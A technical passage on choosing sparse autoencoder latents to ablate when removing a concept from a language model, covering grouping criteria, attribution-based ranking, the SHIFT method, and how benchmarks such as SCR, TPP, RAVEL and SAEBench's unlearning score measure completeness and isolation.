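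In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, important features at the earliest checkpoint were often specific to one language, such as a detector for main verbs in English. Those at later checkpoints more often worked across languages, such as a feature for "boss" that also fired on "jefe" and "chefe". Bayazit and colleagues conclude that features for single languages merge into shared ones. They infer this from which features matter at each checkpoint, and do not trace particular features as they merge.

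These histories don't help much with choosing latents to ablate. Two features that formed at the same training step may have nothing else in common, and neither study used a shared origin to plan an edit. The method also needs more checkpoints than most developers publish.

### Where the family tree breaks down

When a smaller and a larger dictionary are trained separately, no latent in the larger one descends from a latent in the smaller one. Saying that a latent "split into five" therefore only describes a match that someone found after training. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) shows that even dictionaries of the same size match less well across training runs as the number of latents grows.

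Two latents can resemble a child and a broader parent even when neither SAE came before the other. Suvorikova and colleagues compared two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same stories from different random starting points. They measured each latent's share of its SAE's total squared activation, then divided that share among the latents of the other SAE, favouring those that fire on the same inputs. One latent fired on "mom", "dad" and "my", and almost 99% of its share went to a single latent in the other SAE, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's share.

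Composite latents cause a different problem because they have several parents. The "Einstein" latent, for example, partly matches both "scientist" and "Germany". If the editor links each latent to every parent it resembles, a few composites can join unrelated families into one very large group. Allowing only one parent drops "Einstein" from one of its families. It is better to list it under both and use the specification to decide whether to ablate it.

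Grouping latents by lineage also depends on resemblance, because an editor infers the cladogram from matching directions or firing patterns, much as Hennig inferred the descent of species from their traits. Unlike species, latents in two separate dictionaries have no real history of descent for the cladogram to get right or wrong, so the useful test is whether ablating the family gives the intended edit.

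### Grouping latents by what they change

Editors can also group latents by how zeroing them changes the model's output. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may not use a feature even when people can describe it well. They also report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Intervening on a latent gives stronger evidence that the model uses it than a good description or test score does.

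Suvorikova and colleagues define the effect of zeroing latent $j$ as

$$e_j(x) = F\big(x - f_j(x)\,d_j\big) - F(x)$$

where $F$ is the part of the model that turns the activation vector into output scores. They call two latents causally similar if their effects point the same way on the same inputs. When the later layers respond linearly, with a fixed matrix $J$ that turns changes in the activations into changes in the output, this similarity has a simple form:

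$$s_{\text{causal}}(j,k) = s_{\text{act}}(j,k) \times \cos\big(J d_j,\, J d_k\big)$$

The last factor compares what the two directions do to the output. It can be 1 even when the directions are at right angles, so this criterion can find latents that clustering by direction would miss.

But the formula gives the pieces of a split latent a causal similarity near 0, because they rarely fire together and $s_{\text{act}}$ is therefore close to 0. This is a drawback for editing, since ablating any of them might remove the same answer, just on different inputs. To group such pieces, an editor could average each latent's effect over the inputs where it fires, then compare the averages. For the two "blue" latents above, this would give a similarity near 1 instead of 0.

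The editor must also decide which outputs to compare. The latent for the word "short" belongs with the "starts with S" latent if the test covers only spelling, but the two have little in common if it covers meaning. This is a form of the proportionality rule, because the size of the group depends on the desired change.

#### When effects interact

Testing latents one at a time works only if their effects add up. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the numbers of answers that change when the editor zeroes each latent alone, and $\Delta_{12}$ the number that change when both are zero. Their interaction is

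$$I = \Delta_{12} - \Delta_1 - \Delta_2$$

Suppose that a model can answer 25 questions about an address. Ten answers depend on one latent, five depend on another, and either latent is enough for the remaining ten. Zeroing the first latent changes 10 answers and zeroing the second changes 5, but zeroing both changes all 25, so the interaction is 10. If either latent were enough for every question, each would seem to have no effect when zeroed separately.

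The opposite can happen if the model needs both a latent for the novelist and a latent for addresses in general. Zeroing either changes all 25 answers, and zeroing both changes the same 25, so the interaction is −25. The two latents then look like one group, but zeroing the general one would also damage answers about other people's addresses.

The number of tests needed to check for interactions grows quickly with the number of latents. Fifty candidates make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Suvorikova and colleagues don't measure interactions between ablations, and they treat the nonlinear part of each latent's effect as an error to bound. Gradient attribution doesn't capture interactions either, because it estimates each latent's effect from a linear approximation.

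### A constructed example with eight latents

In this invented example, a company has 100 test questions about the novelist's private life and 100 about things the model should keep, including the plots of her novels. It has found eight latents that might affect the answers. We first assume that each answer depends on at most one of these latents.

| Latent | Fires on | Private answers it changes | Other answers it changes |
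|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her home address | 15 (address) | 0 |
| 2 | Her parents and children | 35 (family) | 0 |
| 3 | Her health | 25 (health) | 0 |
| 4 | Her marriage | 15 (marriage) | 0 |
| 5 | The plots of her novels | 0 | 20 |
| 6 | Other novelists from her town | 0 | 10 |
| 7 | A walking tour that passes her house | 10 (address) | 5 |
| 8 | Illness in general | 0 | 10 |

The three criteria divide these latents differently:

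| Criterion | Groups |
|---|---|
| Resemblance (decoder direction) | 1, 2, 4 and 6 (writers' lives); 3 and 8 (illness); 5; 7 |
| Lineage (from a smaller dictionary) | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 (the novelist); 6; 7; 8 |
| Effect (average change in output) | 1 and 7 (her street); 2 and 4 (relatives' names); 3 and 8 (names of illnesses); 5; 6 |

The company is considering two goals. The broad goal is to remove the model's knowledge of her whole private life, so the forget and retain sets have 100 questions each. The narrow goal is to remove only its knowledge of her address, so the forget set has 25 questions and the retain set has the other 175. For each goal, the table includes the group from each criterion that removes the most.

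| Ablated group | Broad goal: completeness | Broad goal: isolation | Narrow goal: completeness | Narrow goal: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance: 1, 2, 4, 6 | 65% | 90% | 60% | 66% |
| Lineage: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 46% |
| Effect: 2, 4 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 71% |
| Effect: 1, 7 | 25% | 95% | 100% | 97% |

Grouping by lineage gives the highest completeness for the broad goal. A person's private life involves many different outputs, such as street names, dates and illnesses, so grouping by effect splits it across several groups. The smaller dictionary had one latent for the novelist, and that latent's descendants cover most of these outputs. They also cover the plots, which the specification protects. Leaving out latent 5 raises isolation to 100% and keeps completeness at 90%. Leaving latent 6 out of the resemblance group also gives 100% isolation, but completeness stays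 at 65%.

**For the narrow goal, grouping by effect works best on both measures.** Latents 1 and 7 have different directions and different parents, but both help the model name her street. Grouping by resemblance or by lineage misses latent 7, so those edits leave ten questions about the address unaffected. They also remove a lot that the narrow goal should keep.

An editor with the broad goal can use the effect groups to find what latents 1 to 4 miss. Adding latent 7 to those four gives 100% completeness and 95% isolation. Combining the effect groups for her street, her relatives and illness would also give 100% completeness, but only 85% isolation, because it would include latent 8. The editor would also have to list every kind of private fact in advance, and could easily forget one.

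The result for lineage depends on a judgement about latent 3. This latent fires on the novelist's health, so the smaller dictionary's latents for the novelist and for illness are both plausible parents. If the editor had chosen illness as the parent, the lineage group's completeness on the broad goal would have been 65%, no better than the resemblance group's.

The result of grouping by effect depends on the latents not interacting. If latents 1 and 7 could each supply the address on all 25 questions, zeroing either one alone would change nothing, and the editor would have no reason to group them. Ablating pairs of latents from the lineage group wouldn't help, because latent 7 isn't in that group. The editor would have to zero the obvious address latent first and then, with it still zeroed, look for others whose removal changes the answer.

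Resemblance is not the best criterion for either goal here, but it takes the least work, because comparing directions requires no second dictionary or ablations. It is most useful when the target consists of near-copies, or for making a first list of candidates that the editor then checks by their effects.

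## Selecting the latents to ablate and how many

Grouping produces a list of candidate latents, sometimes hundreds. The editor still has to rank them and decide how many to ablate and how much to reduce each one's activation. Most rankings measure how closely a latent's activation follows the concept. These rankings take little compute, but a latent can follow a concept closely and still have little effect on the model's answers.

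### Ranking latents by when they fire

Let $y$ be 1 for examples in the forget set $F$ and 0 for examples in the retain set $R$. With each latent's activation averaged over the tokens of an example, four common scores are:

| Score | Formula | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | $\bar f_i^{F} - \bar f_i^{R}$ | The latent is more active on the forget set |
| Frequency difference | $P(f_i > 0 \mid F) - P(f_i > 0 \mid R)$ | It fires on more of the forget examples |
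| Correlation | $\mathrm{cov}(f_i, y)\,/\,(\sigma_{f_i}\sigma_y)$ | Its activation follows the label consistently |
| Probe weight | $\lvert w_i \rvert$ in $\hat y = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\sum_j w_j f_j + b\big)$ | A linear probe relies on it to separate the sets |

The scores can rank latents differently. Suppose one latent fires at strength 10 on 5% of the forget examples, another fires at 0.5 on all of them, and neither fires on the retain set. Both have a mean difference of 0.5, but their frequency differences are 0.05 and 1, and with sets of equal size their correlations are 0.16 and 1. If the first latent represents a rare but harmful subtopic, the editor needs it, but frequency difference and correlation would rank it low.

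Probe weights have a different weakness. When two latents always fire together, a probe can detect the concept from just one, and a sparsity penalty may push the other's weight to zero. An ablation based on those weights would then leave the second latent in place.

No score of this kind seems to be best in general. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared the mean difference, the frequency difference, a combination of the two, and mutual information, which measures how much a latent's activation reveals about the model's behaviour. The paper used the chosen latents for steering, which adds directions to the activations instead of removing them. For steering the sentiment of Llama-2-7B's text, mutual information worked best (66% success) and the combination worst (45%). In Gemma-2-2B the order was reversed, with 44% for mutual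 information and 50% for the combination.

The choice of latents also depends on the examples used for comparison. In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied robots that close their gripper on empty air and carry on as if they held the object. Their basic score is a latent's activation in these failures, minus the average of its activation in successes and in other failures. They then added terms meant to separate this failure from others and to penalise links with success. After they fine-tuned the model to weaken five latents selected with the full score, the failure appeared in 33.5% of runs, compared with 39.9% with the basic score alone.

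The extra terms change the score only slightly. When expanded and rescaled, the full score subtracts 0.6 times the activation in successes and 0.4 times the activation in other failures, while the basic score subtracts 0.5 times each. Either the choice of five targets is very sensitive to small changes in the ranking, or part of the improvement is due to chance.

An editor can also choose latents by their labels. A person or a language model reads the texts on which a latent fires most strongly and writes a description, and the editor picks the latents whose descriptions match the specification. This makes it easy to exclude something like the plots of a novel. But the strongest examples can hide absorption, and a good description doesn't show that the model uses the latent.

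### Estimating what an ablation would do

Attribution estimates the effect of the edit itself. Let $m$ be a score that the edit should lower, such as the log-probability of the novelist's street, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of $m$ with respect to the activation vector at token $t$. Zeroing latent $i$ subtracts $f_{i,t}\,d_i$ at each token, so to a first approximation $m$ changes by

$$A_i = -\sum_t f_{i,t}\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

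A latent that fires once at strength 4, with $d_i \cdot g_t = 0.5$, has an attribution of −2. A latent that fires once at strength 20, with $d_i \cdot g_t = 0.01$, has an attribution of −0.2, although zeroing it makes a change five times as large. One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the attribution of every latent in the dictionary.

The approximation assumes that the gradient stays constant as the latent falls to zero. Marks and colleagues found that this worked well for most latents but underestimated effects in the model's earliest layers. They therefore used integrated gradients, which combines gradients from ten points between the original activation and zero.

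An editor should keep the sign of the attribution, because only a negative value predicts that the ablation will make the answer less likely. It also makes sense to compute attributions on the retain set and rank latents by

$$-A_i^{F} - \mu\,\overline{\lvert A_i^{R} \rvert}$$

where the bar is an average over retain questions and $\mu$ sets the price of disturbing them. The absolute value keeps damage to one question from cancelling an improvement on another.

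### Why activations don't determine an edit's effect

Guo and colleagues prove that scores based on observed activations and outputs generally can't determine what an intervention will do. Suppose, for example, that two latents have equal activations on every collected prompt, but the answer depends on the first latent in one model and on the second latent in another. The two models produce the same data, so every score in the table above treats them alike. But zeroing the first latent changes only the first model's answers. Gradients can distinguish the two models because they measure the response to a change that never occurs in the data.

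In their experiments, more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. But they measured this within groups of at most 11 prompts, and so few prompts can't cover much of a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. With more prompts, the percentage could be lower.

Guo and colleagues also split the gap between a linear probe's prediction and the attribution into three parts:

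- **Curvature.** The probe fits one slope across all prompts, while the model's sensitivity near a particular prompt can be steeper or flatter. (They call this part the Stein residual.)
- **Omitted variables.** In natural text, a latent's activation rises and falls along with other things that the edit leaves alone. The edit can also act on tokens that the probe doesn't use.
- **Covariance of edit and sensitivity.** Suppose a latent fires at 10 on a tenth of prompts, and the output responds to it with a slope of 1 on those prompts and 0 elsewhere. The average effect of zeroing it is −1. Multiplying the average activation by the average slope gives −0.1, a tenth of the real effect.

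The last part matters particularly for ablation, because the amount subtracted varies from prompt to prompt. That part is zero for steering, which adds the same amount every time.

#### How well the predictions matched real ablations

Guo and colleagues zeroed single latents in four models, on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers, and compared the results with both kinds of prediction. The errors below are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

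| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe's results look worse than chance because predictions of zero were counted as having the wrong sign. The probe used only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change for any latent that was inactive there. Probes that averaged over all the tokens mostly avoided this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16–54% of cases, depending on the model, and were usually several times too large.

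In the earlier "Turkish" example, a method that ranks latents by how their activations relate to the answer placed the latent with almost no effect first out of 39 and the one that clearly raised the probability 23rd. The gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations for these two latents, and the actual changes were 0.015 and 0.201.

The researchers had looked for large effects in either direction, and a set of ten latents they chose this way raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.457. An editor who wants to remove an answer could also make it more probable if they rank latents by the size of their attribution and ignore its sign.

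Attribution also worked well for choosing sets of latents. Guo and colleagues picked up to ten latents per task and ablated them on prompts they hadn't used for selection. Sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation or probe weight in all 28 combinations of model and task, and larger than those chosen by mean difference in 24 of them. On Gemma-2-2B, attribution and mean difference were about equal on average. These comparisons measure only the effect on the answer, so they don't show whether the edits spared other knowledge.

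In an experiment on social bias, Shan and Mueller (*Measuring Mechanistic Independence*) used attribution to select latents in Gemma-2-9B and then ablated them. This reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise the demographic associations of names.

### Latents that detect a concept and latents that produce it

A latent that fires on a word doesn't necessarily make the model write it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separates these two roles with two scores. The paper first lists the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most when fed straight to the model's output layer. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that appear in this list.

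For the output score, they greatly increase the latent's activation on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and look at the listed token that the model then ranks highest. If that token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the output score is the increase in

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p$$

compared with the unedited model.

One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it slightly had no effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair, but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "hair".

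Few latents scored highly on both measures. Latents in the first half of the model typically had high input scores, and those in the last third typically had high output scores. Latents in between tended to score low on both.

On AxBench, a separate steering benchmark, choosing latents with high output scores raised the score for Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. The new scores were between 1.2 and 1.9 times those of the same SAEs without this filtering. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold because they compare their results with the benchmark's older SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Prompting the model instead scored about 1.07.

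This evidence comes from adding concepts, and removing one may require different latents. A latent in the middle of the model can supply information that later layers depend on without directly promoting any word, so a low output score is not a good reason to leave it out of an ablation. Attribution includes these indirect effects.

A latent's role also affects how broad the edit is. Zeroing a latent that detects the novelist's name could affect everything the model knows about her, including the plots that the specification protects. Zeroing a latent that produces her street's name could stop the model from naming the street in any context, including when it gives directions to a tourist. The model might still be able to describe where she lives, though.

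### SHIFT: attribution followed by human judgement

Attribution identifies the latents that matter for an answer, but not which of them the specification covers. SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method from Marks and colleagues, combines attribution with human judgement.

They tested it on a classifier that reads short biographies and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. SHIFT has four steps:

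1. Use attribution to find the latents that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the biased training data.
2. Have people read the texts on which each latent fires, and the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Zero the latents judged irrelevant.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still at zero.

In Pythia-70M, the first step found 67 latents, and the reviewers judged 55 of them irrelevant. Many of them promoted words associated with women. The researchers later repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, where they found 46 latents and zeroed 43. The table shows accuracy on the balanced test data. For gender, 50% is ideal because the classifier's answers then carry no information about gender.

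| | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Same number of random latents zeroed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 65.1% | 84.3% |
| Latents chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 80.8% | 53.7% |
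| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

Ablating random latents had no effect, so the improvement depended on which latents the reviewers chose. Their choices worked about as well as a selection made using the balanced data, which SHIFT does not use. In Gemma, the edit removed some information about professions as well as gender, and accuracy for the worst-affected group was only 50.0% until retraining the classifier raised it to 92.9%. Someone who ablates latents to remove a biography from a language model usually has no classifier to retrain, so the damage would remain.

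The Bias in Bios task may be too easy to be informative about harder edits. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows that deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased data is enough to train a classifier with 93.7% accuracy. A private biography has no comparable list of words to delete. Later tests such as spurious correlation removal, which grew out of SHIFT, use more varied data.

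### How many latents to ablate

The same post also gives evidence on set size, because its authors divided the 55 Pythia latents into two groups:

| Latents zeroed | Accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 latents just after the embedding layer | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The other 45 | 84.0% | 58.5% |
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |

From a baseline of 61.9%, ablating the ten latents alone gained about 24 points and ablating the other 45 gained about 22, but ablating all 55 together gained only 27. The two groups largely remove the same information, probably because the later latents depend on the earlier ones. Ten well-chosen latents were therefore almost enough, and the number of latents ablated is a poor measure of how much an edit removes.

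Ablating too few latents can also leave a concept intact. Suppose four latents each add 1 to the activation along some direction, and the model answers correctly as long as the total is at least 2. Its score falls steadily to zero as the total drops from 2 to 1. Ablating one or two of the latents then has no effect on the score, and ablating a third reduces it to zero.

| Latents zeroed | Total along the direction | Score |
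|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

An editor who gives up after two ablations have no effect would miss the point, just afterward, at which the edit works. Plain attribution also misses these latents, because the score is flat at the starting point, so the gradient is zero. Averaging the gradient while turning all four latents down together would find them.

Using more latents can make an edit less effective. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of latents from 100 to 1,500, steering success usually rose quickly and then levelled off, but in some cases it fell. They also built 32 sets of 100 latents, each combining the top 50 from a ranking with 50 chosen at random from those ranked 51st to 150th. Some of these sets beat the ordinary top 100. The best of 32 sets will often look good by chance, so this is weak evidence for any particular set, but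 it does suggest that the order in the middle of a ranking matters little.

Liu and colleagues think feature splitting is part of the reason, since only some pieces of a split concept score highly. They add each top latent's nearest neighbours by decoder direction, at a strength proportional to their similarity, and take fewer latents from further down the ranking. Average success rose in all 24 comparisons, usually by less than two points. An ablation could adapt this method by zeroing the top latents and partly suppressing their neighbours, although nobody seems to have tested this.

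The effects of ablating large sets are also harder to predict. For the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", Guo and colleagues ablated two sets of ten latents. The summed attributions predicted that the edits would make "Italian" more likely, by 0.176 and 0.316 standard deviations, but both made it less likely. When they ablated single latents on the same prompt, the effects were close to the predictions.

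### How strongly to suppress them

Partial suppression lets an editor choose how strongly to suppress latents as well as which ones, so the number of latents alone doesn't describe the edit. Reducing 80 latents by a quarter removes as much in total as zeroing 20 latents of the same average strength, but spreads the change over four times as many latents. The contrast-weighted suppression in the study of fictional authors is one example of partial suppression.

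A weaker edit to a mixed latent reduces both the damage and the benefit. Suppose a latent fires at 10 on the novelist's health and at 2 on illness in general. Halving its activations leaves 5 and 1. Capping them at 2 removes most of the latent's activity on her health without changing it on illness in general. Capping works only when the target activates the latent more strongly than neighbouring concepts do, which the editor can check on the retain set.

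Rankings based on gradients become less reliable as edits get stronger. Guo and colleagues steered with latents chosen for their statistical link to the answer. When they moved a latent by its largest natural activation, the effect per unit differed from the gradient-based attribution by more than half in 4–24% of cases, depending on the model. At five times that distance, the share was 65–74%. Clamping the biology latent 9163 to −20 moves it by up to about 31, nearly three times its natural maximum on the test questions. An editor who clamps latents this far should test the actual edit on a sample of candidates instead of relying on the ranking.

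### When to stop adding latents

Neither the ranking nor the number of latents shows when an edit is complete, so the editor has to measure whether it is. This requires three separate sets of forget and retain examples: one to rank the latents, one to decide how many to ablate, and one to test the final edit.

The editor ablates larger and larger sets and records what each step gains and costs. Adding more latents is worthwhile while

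$$c_{\text{miss}}\,n_F\,\Delta_F > c_{\text{over}}\,n_R\,\Delta_R$$

Here $\Delta_F$ is the extra share of target answers that the step removes, and $\Delta_R$ is the extra share of other answers that it disturbs. $n_F$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of target and other questions that users ask, and the costs come from the specification. In this invented example for the novelist, users ask 1,000 questions about her private life for every 9,000 about related subjects, and exposing a private fact is ten times as bad as losing a harmless one.

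| Latents zeroed | Private answers removed | Other answers disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 82% | 1.1% |
| 40 | 90% | 2.6% |
| 80 | 93% | 7.4% |

Going from 20 to 40 latents removes 80 more private answers and disturbs 135 other answers. If each private answer removed counts ten times as much as each other answer disturbed, the step is worth taking, by 800 to 135. Going from 40 to 80 removes only 30 more private answers and disturbs 432 others, which is 300 against 432, so the editor should stop at 40. The same rule can compare suppression strengths, with a different suppression weight in each row of the table.

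The editor should look at a few sizes beyond the apparent stopping point, because a step with no effect may come just before one that works, as with the four latents above. The editor should also be careful with small differences. If the forget set has 100 questions, the rise from 90% to 93% is only three questions.

An ablation can score well overall and still leave many answers on one topic intact. If ablating the 40 latents removes only four of the ten answers about the novelist's health, the next 40 in the overall ranking are unlikely to be the best fix. The editor should keep the first 40 at zero and rerank the remaining latents using only the health questions.

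## Testing whether the edit was clean

Once the editor has chosen which latents to suppress and how far, they can test the edit on the third set of examples, which they did not use for either choice. The test should measure how much of the concept the edit removed and what else it changed. It also needs controls, because almost any large change to the activations will make a model get some questions wrong.

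### Measuring completeness and isolation

On multiple-choice questions, a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. Completeness should therefore compare the fall in accuracy with the largest fall that forgetting could cause:

$$C = \frac{A_F - A'_F}{A_F - g}$$

$A_F$ and $A'_F$ are the accuracies on the forget set before and after the edit, and $g$ is the accuracy of guessing. When Khoriaty and colleagues clamped five latents, accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 58.6% to 29.9%. Guessing gives 25%, so completeness was 85%. An accuracy far below guessing is a warning sign, because a model that reliably avoids the right answer probably still represents it.

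To test isolation, the editor should count the retained answers that change, because the change in accuracy can understate that number. If an edit breaks 30 of 1,000 answers and corrects 25 others, accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, but 55 answers have changed.

If none of $n$ test questions draws out a private fact, up to about $3/n$ of all such questions could still do so (at 95% confidence). With 100 questions, that limit is 3%. With only ten questions about the novelist's health, the exact limit is 26%.

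### SCR and TPP: removing a signal from a classifier

Benchmarks for SAEs measure the same two properties on standard tasks. Karvonen and colleagues designed spurious correlation removal (SCR) as an automatic version of SHIFT, with attribution in place of human reviewers. They train a classifier on biased data, such as the biographies of professors and nurses used to test SHIFT. They then zero the latents that contribute most to a separate gender probe, and test the classifier on balanced data:

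$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before the ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. In the SHIFT experiment on Pythia-70M, these were 61.9%, 88.5% and 93.0%, which would give a score of 0.86. A negative score means the ablation made the classifier worse.

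Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classes and one probe for each. If $D_{ij}$ is the drop in accuracy of the probe for class $j$ after zeroing the latents selected for class $i$, then

$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\, D_{ii} - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\, D_{ij}$$

Here is an invented example with three professions, in percentage points:

| Latents zeroed | Accountant probe | Dentist probe | Attorney probe |
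|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 20 | 2 | 6 |
| Dentist | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| Attorney | 5 | 3 | 12 |

The drops on the diagonal average 16 points and the others average 3, so the score, which is the difference, is 0.13. The table also suggests that accountants and attorneys share some latents, which the score doesn't show. Average drops of 40 and 27 points would give the same score with far more damage, so an editor should report both averages.

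Both scores measure what a classifier can predict from the edited activations. Neither involves running the rest of the language model, which may use those activations differently.

### RAVEL: moving Paris to Japan

RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one fact about something and leave its other facts alone. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

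Karvonen and colleagues encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE. They then train a mask that selects which latents of "Paris" should take their values from "Tokyo", decode the result and put it back into the model. The mask learns from 7,000 examples, half of which reward changing the target fact and half of which reward preserving the others. A further 3,000 examples provide the test. The disentanglement score is

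$$\text{RAVEL} = \frac{\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation}}{2}$$

Cause is the share of cases in which the target fact changes as intended, and Isolation is the share in which another fact stays the same. If the country changes as intended in 68% of cases and the language stays the same in 74%, the score is 0.71.

An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because its Cause would be 0 and, if the SAE reconstructed the activations well enough, its Isolation would be near 1. That makes about 0.5 a better baseline for this score than zero.

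### The unlearning score

SAEBench's unlearning score is the closest of the four to a practical removal. It builds on the method of Farrell and colleagues and uses hazardous biology as the target:

1. Discard every latent that fires on more than a set share of ordinary Wikipedia text (0.1% or 1%).
2. Of the rest, take the 10 or 20 latents that fire most often on the biology texts.
3. Clamp them to −25, −50, −100 or −200 wherever they fire.
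4. Measure accuracy on biology questions and on unrelated subjects, using only questions that the unedited model answers correctly in every order of the options.

This gives 16 edits. Karvonen and colleagues discard those that reduce accuracy on the unrelated subjects below 99%, and keep the lowest biology accuracy among the rest. Subtracting it from 1 gives a score that rises with forgetting:

$$U = 1 - \min_{e\,:\,A_R(e)\, \geq\, 0.99} A_F(e)$$

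Suppose three edits leave biology accuracy at 82%, 70% and 35%, and accuracy on other subjects at 99.6%, 99.2% and 97.5%. The third edit lowers accuracy on other subjects too much to count, so the score comes from the second edit and is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

The best of 16 edits will look slightly better than a single planned edit would. The layer can also matter more than the dictionary. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, the score was close to zero at the latest layer tested in each model, regardless of dictionary size.

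### Why zeroing is a stricter test than steering

The unlearning score sets the selected latents to strong negative values, and RAVEL replaces their values with ones from another input. Only SCR and TPP set latents to zero, which is a stricter test of whether the selected latents carry the whole concept.

Suppose ten latents each add 1 along a concept's direction, and the editor has found only one of them. Zeroing that latent reduces the total from 10 to 9, which leaves the concept almost intact. Clamping it to −10 instead reduces the total to −1, so the concept seems to be gone even though the editor missed nine of the ten latents. The clamp may still fail on inputs where the known latent is inactive and the other nine are active.

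An editor who plans to clamp latents should therefore also run the edit once with the same latents set to zero. If only the clamped version works, the selected latents probably don't match the boundary in the specification.

### How reliable are these scores?

David Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, audited six of its measures in May 2026. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* describes three tests: rerunning each measure on the same SAE, tracking scores during SAE training, and comparing scores with the ground truth on synthetic data.

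#### Running the same test again

The first test ran each measure five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. Since the SAE stayed the same, any spread in the scores is noise. The right-hand column shows how far apart two SAEs should be, with one run each, before the difference means anything:

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
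|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The RAVEL score barely varied, even though the two scores it averages, Cause and Isolation, each had a standard deviation of almost 0.02. They must have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out, so someone editing a model who cares more about one of them can't rely on the average.

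#### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. RAVEL scores rose over training. TPP scores rose when the test ablated 10 latents or fewer, but fell in all four SAEs when it ablated 50 or more. SCR scores with 10 latents fell in two of the four.

The audit treats a falling score as a fault in the measure. That is the natural reading, but longer training could also make an SAE worse for ablation, for instance by increasing absorption. Deciding between these explanations requires data whose true features are known.

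#### Synthetic data with family trees

The audit used such data from SynthSAEBench, the artificial activations on which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested Matryoshka SAEs. Its 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of them belong to 128 family trees. Each tree has one root and three generations below it, with four children per parent.

At most one of the four siblings can fire at a time, and a child fires more strongly when its parent does. This imitates nested categories such as animal, dog and golden retriever. Some features in different trees also tend to occur together. The most common features fire on up to 40% of inputs and the rarest on about one in 2,000. On average, 34 features are active per input.

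The audit trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five architectures at seven levels of sparsity. It also built a perfect dictionary from the 4,096 most common true features. For SCR it chose pairs of features from different trees, treated one as the target and the other as the unwanted signal, and trained a classifier on inputs where the two always agreed. It then calculated the rank correlation between each score and how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones:

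| Latents ablated | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | +0.46 |
| 500 | −0.64 | +0.60 |

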